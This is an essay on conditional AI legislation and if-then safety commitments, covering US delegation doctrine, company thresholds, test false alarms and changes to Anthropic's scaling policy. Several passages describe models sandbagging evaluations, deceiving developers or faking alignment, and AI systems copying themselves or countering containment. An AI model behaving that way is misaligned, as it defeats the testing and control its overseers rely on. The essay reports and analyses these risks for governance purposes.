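# Conditional legislation and pre-agreed red lines for fast-moving AI

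## Slow lawmaking, fast AI and the idea of deciding in advance

Conditional legislation is law that a legislature passes now but whose main effect begins only when someone finds that a stated fact exists. That fact is the trigger, and whatever the law then requires or permits is the response. The United States has had laws of this kind since the 1790s, mostly about trade. Under these laws, a duty rises or an embargo ends once the President finds that a foreign government has taken a specified action. Since late 2023, AI companies, legislators and diplomats have taken up the same approach for AI. Some of their proposals set out what must happen if a model proves able to do something dangerous, or if an AI system causes a given amount of harm. Others set red lines, which are behaviours, uses or capabilities that the parties agree must never occur.

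Deciding in advance is meant to address the decision-speed gap, which is the difference between how fast an AI-driven danger can develop and how fast an institution can decide on a response. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while a bill has to pass two chambers and get a signature, and a treaty usually takes years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had this gap in mind in June 2026 when he wrote of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". A few days later, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* took up the phrase and suggested that it may be too kind.

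### Where the time goes

Response time has four parts. Somebody has to detect the event, establish that it meets the trigger, authorise action, and carry the action out. Here is an example with invented numbers, in days:

| Part of the response | No law in place | Law already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | 10 | 10 |
| Establishing that it meets the trigger | 3 | 3 |
| Authorising action | 200 | about 0 |
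| Carrying it out | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 214 | about 14 |

The prior law removes about 93 percent of the delay, nearly all of it from the third row. The legislature still spends the 200 days, but it does so before there is an emergency. If the harm becomes irreversible on day five, however, a 14-day response is as useless as a 214-day one. Establishing the facts takes three days and execution takes one, so detection would have to take less than a day, and a shutdown statute does not speed up detection.

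Lawmakers can gain time by choosing a trigger that comes earlier in the chain of events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by what they target, and each target needs its own means of detection. A ban on a capability requires testing before release, a ban on a use requires policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome requires incident reports and liability. A regulator that tests for a capability may start months before one that waits for the damage to begin, but it may also act on a danger that would never have materialised.

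Establishing the facts takes longer than it might seem. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, by emergency phone line if necessary, and that the agency then coordinate containment. But a provider may first need to consult experts on whether the event counts as an incident, while the agency wants to hear at once. A law passed in advance could even lengthen this stage, because a company that would automatically lose its main product after a finding has a strong reason to contest it.

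Execution also needs preparation that legal authority doesn't supply. For loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says a country should have three things ready: authority to order emergency shutdowns across sectors, networks that operators can already split into isolated segments, and emergency controls over the allocation of computing power. Only the first can be put in place just by passing a law. The paper also predicts that such systems will anticipate containment and prepare countermeasures, so execution within one day looks optimistic.

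### The argument and its four premises

The argument for deciding in advance holds only if four things are true: deliberation is slow, the danger can be described beforehand, agreement is easier before anyone knows who will bear the burden, and the commitment will bind when the time comes.

Legislatures are slow, and in the United States the slowness is intentional. In his dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, a Supreme Court case on delegated power, Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) explained that the framers of the Constitution made lawmaking arduous both to protect liberty and to force deliberation. He quoted Alexander Hamilton on "errors which flow from want of due deliberation". If legislators pass a law before an emergency, they can still deliberate, and they can do so at a calmer time. That seems a better argument for such laws than speed alone.

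Executives can act within hours, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its order led Anthropic to take two models offline. A law written in advance therefore helps an executive more by settling the rules than by adding speed. Without such a law, a president has to rely on existing general powers, which may turn out not to cover the case. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, which the President had based on its words "regulate . . . importation" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariffs had stayed in force through the litigation because the lower courts paused their own rulings against them. Officials who improvise from a broad statute can act fast and find out much later that the statute never gave them the authority.

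The second premise, that the danger can be described beforehand, is weaker. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, which take the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he wrote that the risks that get attention today may not be the ones that matter, and that harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by reacting afterwards than by committing in advance. He replied that foresight needn't be perfect. Strong security around a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, helps against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of.

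Even when a danger is well understood, someone has to decide where to set the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. A usable threshold is therefore a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure. In early 2025, most AI-specific thresholds were based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Operations are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for the danger.

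The third premise has a good argument behind it. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can sign the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects them next year expects real protections soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects to do little beyond some testing. Neither has to persuade the other. But this kind of agreement depends on uncertainty about whether the restrictions will take effect, and there is much less uncertainty about who would bear the burden. A small number of developers build frontier models, the most capable ones existing at a given time, and those developers know that a rule about frontier models would apply to them. Uncertainty therefore does less to help people agree on a rule for AI than on, say, an insurance pool whose members are all equally likely to have a fire.

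As for binding, the primer is blunt: in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Different cases test different premises. Company safety frameworks and the incident thresholds in proposed shutdown laws mainly test whether the danger can be described beforehand. Capability ceilings and international red lines depend heavily on early agreement. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause and the older triggers from budget law, Syria and Iran test whether a commitment binds. The June 2026 order tests the premise about slowness, because the institution behind it was not slow.

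### Four forms of commitment

People use "red line" and "tripwire" loosely for arrangements that work quite differently once the trigger is met.

When a statute prescribes an automatic response, nobody decides whether to act. An official may still have to determine whether the triggering condition has been met, but if it has, the response follows.

A discretionary power gives an official authority in advance but does not require the official to use it. Congress created an early one in June 1794, when it authorised President Washington to lay an embargo on ships in American ports whenever he thought public safety required it. The power applied only while Congress was not in session, so it closed a decision-speed gap by letting the president act when Congress could not.

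A company that makes a voluntary promise judges its own compliance. By 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would publish frameworks setting thresholds of intolerable risk, though most had yet to write them. The main advantage of a promise over a statute is that it can take effect the day the company publishes it.

An agreement between states has to work without a government above them. Some triggers in such agreements work anyway. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox. But that rule triggers only a report. It is harder to get states to agree that a finding will trigger a burdensome response.

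### What American law allows

In the United States, an objector to a conditional AI law would probably start with the Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress and, on the traditional reading, forbids Congress to delegate it. The objector could argue that if a shutdown rule takes effect when an official makes a finding, the official has made the law.

US courts have upheld contingent legislation for two centuries. Under this theory, Congress settles the policy and leaves others to find the facts that bring it into operation. The *Constitution Annotated* (GPO, 2017), an official commentary, distinguishes it from the theory that Congress may state a general rule and let others "fill up the details". Contingent legislation goes back to *The Brig Aurora* (1813), in which the Supreme Court upheld trade restrictions on Britain that revived when the President proclaimed that France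 had stopped violating American neutral commerce.

The fullest statement came from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. Its third section required the President to suspend that exemption for any producing country whose own duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it set the duties that would then apply. Marshall Field & Co., an importer seeking a refund of duties on woollen dress goods, argued among other things that this section gave the President the power to tax.

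Justice John Marshall Harlan rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had chosen the policy and fixed the duties in advance. The President had to examine other countries' tariffs and find a fact. Once he found it, he had to issue the proclamation, with discretion only over how long the suspension lasted. He was the "mere agent of the lawmaking department", and the suspension took effect "upon a named contingency". Harlan also reviewed nearly a century of earlier statutes, including the 1794 embargo power, to show that Congress had always passed laws of this kind.

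The reasoning in *Field* has a weakness, because whether a foreign tariff is "unreasonable" is a matter of judgment, unlike a ship's tonnage. The president had to act once he found a tariff unreasonable, but a president who preferred not to act could simply decline to find it so. Two justices disagreed with the majority on the delegation question. An AI law can have the same loose trigger. If it orders a shutdown when officials find "unacceptable risk", the shutdown is automatic on paper but close to discretionary in practice.

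*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further. The case concerned imported barium dioxide taxed at six cents a pound instead of the statutory four, because the President had raised the duty under the "flexible tariff" of 1922. That law told the President to set new rates himself, adjusting duties to equal the difference between foreign and American production costs, after the Tariff Commission had investigated and heard the interested parties. Chief Justice William Howard Taft conceded that the difference might be hard to determine exactly, but thought the aim perfectly clear. He wrote that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down "an intelligible principle" to which the official must conform. He added that when the right time for a law to take effect depends on future conditions, Congress may leave the timing to an executive.

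Congress can write the consequence itself into the statute, as in 1890, or write a formula for determining it, as in 1922. An AI statute could do the first by requiring the developer to withdraw the model, or the second by requiring the agency to impose the measures needed to bring the risk below a set level.

The intelligible-principle test is still the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a six-justice majority asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the delegated authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had stayed within them. Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole national economy than when it concerns the definition of a grain elevator. But the Harvard Law Review's comment on the ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls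 the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One of those laws let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas without first making any finding.

Judges who want a stricter test also allow factual triggers. In his *Gundy* dissent, Gorsuch accepted that Congress may make a rule depend on executive fact-finding, even where the consequences are large. His examples were *The Brig Aurora* and the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress declared lawful on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct the East River. A federal AI trigger that names a fact and a consequence therefore has strong legal support. The 2026 tariff ruling suggests naming the response explicitly as a further precaution, since a court that reads "regulate" narrowly for tariffs may do the same for shutdowns.

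### Two questions for any trigger

A valid law can still fail in use, mainly in two ways. People who did not help draft the trigger may be unable to apply it, or the response may not happen when it has serious downsides.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) addressed the first question in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They built an eight-step test for deciding which AI incidents should be escalated internationally, applied it to ten incidents, and compared it with existing rules. The test worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. In other cases, problems often arose before the trigger was reached, because definitions were missing or nobody held the necessary data.

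Their examples from current law are either hard to apply or triggered too late. The European Union's AI Act counts as a serious incident any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply that, a developer would have to list every such obligation, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its logs. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, has thresholds that anyone can apply: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. But these are met only after the disaster, and a breach that does real harm to 10,000 users can fall below both. Under the same law, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and a developer that detects the theft may be unable to find out what the thief does next.

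The smallpox rule shows that a trigger can be both precise and early, though it helps that doctors know exactly what smallpox is. Some harms have no distinct event to recognise. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. A trigger that fires whenever the harm is present would fire all the time, so they propose watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, much as banks do with fraud losses.

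The second question is about time inconsistency, where a response that was best to promise beforehand may not be best to carry out when the moment comes. Suppose a parent tells two children that if they fight in the car, nobody goes to the beach. The threat is sensible because, if it works, the parent never has to carry it out. But if the children fight anyway, the parent has already packed the lunch, wants to swim, and cannot undo the fight by turning the car around. Driving on is now the more attractive choice, at least for today. The children can work this out too, and if they do, the threat loses its force before the trip begins.

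A frontier developer that promised to pause at some capability threshold has more to lose by keeping its word, because it will reach that threshold with a valuable product and competitors close behind. The Carnegie Endowment primer allows for this with "escape clauses", which let a company stop honouring its commitment if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building something more capable. Such a clause is defensible, because a company that paused alone might only hand the lead to a careless rival, but it also excuses the company when it would lose most by pausing. Sometimes a company has a good reason to break its promise, such as bad tests or a danger that turned out smaller than it looked. A company that has simply lost its resolve can give the same explanation, so outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened.

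The usual remedy is to make backing out slow, public or expensive, and forms of commitment differ a good deal in how well they do this. A country that withdraws from a treaty must answer to the other governments. A statute binds officials, but the legislature can repeal or postpone it, as Congress has done with automatic budget cuts. A company can quickly rewrite its own policy.

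## If-then commitments: acting when a dangerous capability appears

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment set out the general form of an if-then commitment. If the required protections aren't ready, the developer delays deploying the model, or even developing it, until they are. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies along these lines. But company policies also serve commercial and legal purposes, so Karnofsky made up a cleaner example and worked through it from the danger to the response.

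### An adviser on weapons of mass destruction

The danger in his example is a model that could replace a human expert in advising on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging messages, pictures and video. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser.

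The trigger is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to his footnotes, this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the subject. A "substantial chance" could mean more than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

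In the most direct test, researchers would recruit people who fit that description and have them try to make and release a weapon. One group would get the model, basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and a second group would get everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky listed substitutes, starting with the most informative. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks about as hard as the real ones, using a pathogen that can't spread between people. A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise novices over Slack, which would show where they get stuck and supply questions for automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

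Most tests in 2024 were of this last kind. Answering questions is much easier than helping somebody build a weapon, so a model that does badly on these tests is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the commitment requires two protections. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. The first protection is worth little without the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, can check the first protection by trying to extract the advice. For the second, a team at the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed to stop different kinds of attackers.

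If the developer cannot provide both protections, it must not deploy the model or even store it. Taken literally, this rule could require deleting a model that was very expensive to train. Karnofsky therefore expects the developer to pause earlier, when tests show that a model is nearing the threshold.

Whether a model crosses this threshold also depends on things outside AI. Tight enough controls on DNA synthesis and other key materials might make these weapons infeasible to build even with expert advice, which would make the same model much less dangerous.

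### Earlier roots and the call for a blueprint

Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea the year before. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. It asked developers to state which abilities would be too dangerous for their current protections, what those protections were, and how they would test for the abilities. It also asked them to state what they would do if a model became too dangerous for those protections, and how outsiders could check that they had done it.

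One of METR's two examples was close to Karnofsky's. The other was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles in the outside world. A developer that found this ability before its security was strong enough might confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause further development. METR also considered abilities that could lead to human extinction. Adequate protections against those might require major advances in basic science, so a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely. An if-then rule therefore amounts to a ban when no one knows how to provide the protections it requires.

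Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind the same month. In a statement for Britain's AI safety summit that autumn, it credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, and said each of its safety levels had an "if-then structure".

A year later, a group of academics asked policymakers for something similar. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) called for a "blueprint" that maps conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Like Karnofsky, the group hoped that people who disagree about the odds could still agree on a response. They set four milestones: a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk compared with existing technology, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based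 AI Policy* (2025) dismissed these milestones as "unworkably vague", which seems fair because Bommasani and colleagues, unlike Karnofsky in the same month, did not work through a single condition and its response.

The AI newsletter Transformer noted that the two proposals were similar and described three views on who should be in charge. Companies could make commitments voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and keep commitments but let them choose the content, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred the second option. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises, and that nobody yet knew enough to put particular thresholds into law. It also warned against waiting for a model to cross a threshold before legislating, because a law that took another 24 months might come too late.

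### Making a threshold usable

Before it can test anything, a developer needs a threat model, which is an account of who would cause the harm, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the AI would make easier. If the hardest part of making a pathogen is handling it in the laboratory, testers won't learn much from a model's score on written questions. Threat models for abilities that don't exist yet are inevitably speculative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

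The developer then picks a proxy test and a trigger score at which the response begins. The trigger score has to be below the score at which the danger starts, because models improve between tests and protections take time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger starts at a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and the protections take four months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger score just after a test. The developer finds out two months later and needs another four months to respond. Scores rise 30 points in those six months, so the trigger score can be no higher than 50.

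If progress doubles in speed, the trigger has to fall to 20. Nearly every model might set it off at that level, and the developer would do better to build the protections straight away.

Testing a model only before release isn't enough, because new tools and further training can add abilities later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and found testing schedules in nine. Companies typically planned to test during training, before deployment and afterwards.

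Companies also usually judge the results themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Karnofsky, who later worked on Anthropic's policy from the inside, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff knew the company would have to pause or slow down on its own, possibly at great cost, if they found a model over one of the next thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there. Outside auditors would have less at stake, and his 2024 primer had already argued that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on them and on regulation.

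### How far company thresholds differ

Britain's technology department proposed a sensible standard for thresholds, that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected complaints that company thresholds fall short of this standard. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in the first version of its framework.

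OpenAI has since reworded that threshold, but the policies that METR compared in December 2025 still varied widely. Here are five companies' criteria for biological and similar weapons, though Anthropic has since replaced the policy that its criterion comes from.

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
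| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Enough to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon |
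| xAI | Anyone who asks | Not applicable | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 4 percent with 2021 tools to 12 percent would cross Karnofsky's line of 10 percent. It would probably cross OpenAI's too, since it triples the novice's chances, though someone could dispute whether that is "meaningful". It probably wouldn't cross Amazon's, because a person who fails 88 percent of the time isn't producing anything reliably. If a rival had already released a free model that gets novices to 11 percent, and that model counted as an existing tool, the new one would add only one percentage point under Amazon's wording, though OpenAI's comparison would still be with 2021. When the baseline includes existing tools, several companies could each release a model that adds very little to the one before, and no release would trigger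 a response.

The xAI criterion is the easiest to apply, since anyone with the list of questions could count the answers. But it measures how often the model refuses, which is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the refusals.

Thresholds for hacking differed even more. Magic, a small coding company, set its threshold at a model that would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to investigate and said it would decide on a threshold later.

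The responses also varied. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Microsoft wrote that it would pause both if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. One of Google DeepMind's examples of acceptable risk was a model whose security matched what others applied to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Under that test, Google could justify weak security if security was weak across the industry. This test and the OpenAI chief executive's freedom to accept remaining risk make some of the commitments look more like discretionary powers than automatic responses.

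Pistillo proposes replacing each company's broad thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a dangerous one requires. Standards bodies would agree on the list and every company would test for the same abilities, so outsiders could compare results across companies. Somebody would still have to decide how many of these abilities a model needs before it is dangerous.

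### What the tests miss

A model that fails a test may succeed with different instructions, extra training or better tools, and a determined user has much longer to find these than a testing team does. Karnofsky recommended giving experienced researchers the time and resources to find out the most a model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to do this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found in 2025 that testers had a limited set of techniques for drawing out abilities, and no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

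Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. If its training data included the questions or similar ones, the model may be repeating memorized answers that would be no use in a real laboratory. Test designers therefore try to keep their material off the public web.

A harder problem is a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and defines it as an ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that diverges significantly from performance under real conditions. More effort from the testers may not fix it, since the model could underperform on every test. In the framework that METR compared, OpenAI listed sandbagging among its research topics, areas it isn't yet ready to treat as tracked risks with their own thresholds.

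### False alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The numbers are invented, and probably kinder than today's tests deserve. On average, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
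| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Not dangerous | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| Total | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

The test classifies about 95 percent of models correctly, but only 1.8 of its 6.7 alarms, or about 27 percent, are true. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the safe models produces more false alarms than true ones.

Responding every time can still make sense. On these numbers, a developer stops one dangerous model for every 3.7 responses, so responding is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than 3.7 times as much harm as a response costs. The harm from a weapon that could kill millions of people would easily exceed that. But the developer bears the cost of every response, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer may not find responding worthwhile.

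Experience makes this worse. If alarms are independent and false at these rates, there is a 39 percent chance that the first three are all false. A board that has delayed three products because of false alarms will probably want much more evidence before it delays a fourth. True alarms may not restore its confidence either, because if the protections work, no disaster follows and it can look as though there was never any danger. METR raised this concern from the start, writing in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

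One remedy is to test the flagged models again. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, about 87 percent of the remaining alarms are true. But the two tests together miss 19 percent of dangerous models, up from 10 percent with the first test alone. The mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. A safe model that resembles a dangerous one closely enough to set off a false alarm on one test may well do so on the next, and a dangerous model that sandbags on one may sandbag on both.

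A better approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm could trigger closer monitoring of users and tighter security, which do some good even if the alarm is false. A pause would require confirmation. Confirmation takes time, so the alarm would have to be set further below the danger level, which would make alarms more frequent.

### Does the scheme react too late?

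Some critics object that if-then commitments are reactive, since nothing happens until there is evidence. This is true of some triggers. For example, a government might promise to act once someone has done substantial harm with a weapon they could not have made without AI. Such a promise is easy to agree on, but the first case could be an unacceptably large catastrophe.

The reply is that the trigger can be set much earlier. A government could act when participants in a controlled study complete dangerous steps with a model's help and a comparison group fails without it. The first response might just be a larger, more realistic study, followed by restrictions if the result holds up. For self-copying AI, the trigger could be a model demonstrating the main skills involved, long before any model has escaped. Someone has to pay for this testing before anyone knows whether the danger is real,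 but it costs far less than restricting every model in the meantime.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself combines both kinds of trigger. A model reaches the "critical" level if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Several generations might have arrived by the time the second condition is met.

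Developers can go further and reverse the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Pistillo wants companies to commit to making one at set points in development and deployment, and to base their protections on how convincing it is. A failure to show safety then becomes the trigger, so missing evidence no longer counts in the developer's favour.

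Karnofsky reports that Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, switching on stronger protections when it no longer had a convincing argument that the danger was small. More than nine months later, after a substantial effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the gap between these two findings a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. That evidence was enough for Anthropic to justify extra safeguards, but he fears that a company that paused alone on it would seem to be crying wolf. Early triggers therefore answer the objection well when the response is fairly modest, but much less well when it is a pause.

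### Do thresholds drift?

People get used to what AI can do, so an ability that would once have alarmed them can seem like an ordinary product feature by the time a model has it. One proposed remedy is "retroactive if-then commitments", meaning the commitments a careful person would have written in, say, 2020. That person might well have wanted a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. Under this proposal, developers should act as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the developers have put them in place.

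Anyone who now imagines a commitment that could have been written in 2020 already knows how the tests turned out, so they can pick conditions that models have since met. A careful person in 2020 might also have been wrong about what was dangerous. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of that year's tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A commitment that nobody may revise would preserve such mistakes.

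The argument still has merit, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that relaxes a threshold has learned something or just grown comfortable. A fixed comparison helps, such as OpenAI's use of the tools of 2021. It would help more if companies published the reasoning behind each threshold when they set it. A company that later wanted to raise a threshold would then have a harder time justifying the change unless it could point to a step in the threat model that turned out to be wrong.

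### What legislators took up

Karnofsky and METR both hoped that company commitments would lead to regulation. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, people disputed whether this had happened. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that policymakers had shown much less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones, such as liability for harm and moratoriums on new data centres. He thought that safety advocates should have spent the previous three years telling policymakers that AI was already moving too fast. A defender of conditional commitments replied that he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, as opposed to requiring reports on large ones, and more interest in rules built around testing. Another participant conceded that the critic's view had held up better than their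 own.

Karnofsky saw a partial success in that much of the most promising regulation required companies to have a policy of this general kind, though none had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation.

The legal texts combine direct duties with conditional ones. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. This duty applies whether or not any model is dangerous. The framework's thresholds are conditional, but the developer writes them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including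 at least one that the model has not reached, and may proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable.

This is roughly the middle course that Transformer recommended in 2024. It addresses the worry that companies will ignore their own promises, since a Californian developer is now legally required to follow its framework. It does much less to make those promises precise, because SB 53 does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much or who would have to receive it. A developer could probably comply using any of the wordings in the table above.

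## Anthropic's scaling policy and the withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of if-then commitments. For more than two years, it promised in that policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. In November it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by then its policy no longer required a pause.

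### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

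Each level had its own required protections. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Scaling included any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It tracked "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed if training techniques had never improved. The tests were supposed to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began, and Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase and also every three months. In the worst case, a model would pass the trigger point just after one test and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next, which would still be only two-thirds of the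 dangerous level.

If a test triggered and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic could continue training once it had switched them on. Otherwise, it would stop training while it analysed the risk. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put the level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them.

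All these decisions belonged to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could order a pause or veto a change to the policy. A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure the company kept its commitments and report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust.

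In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic warned against a "race to the bottom", saying that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. The company could loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but it would still consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government that autumn, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

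### From a promise to a recommendation

The policy has changed often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log, which includes these changes:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Routine tests every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one, and a new one for weapons programmes run by states |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | A narrower security standard |
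| February 2026 | 3.0 | A complete rewrite, without the unilateral promise to pause |
| Early April 2026 | 3.1 | A clearer threshold for AI research, and a note that the company remains free to pause |
| Late April 2026 | 3.2 | More power for the Trust over outside reviews |

Some of the early changes came from trouble applying the triggers. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. The company judged the risk to be minimal, and it was probably right about the models of 2024. But it had set the size of the buffer, which was supposed to make the pause come in time, before it knew how to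 measure it.

A more awkward change came in May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. It first had to meet that standard the same month. Anthropic logged the change as a minor revision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

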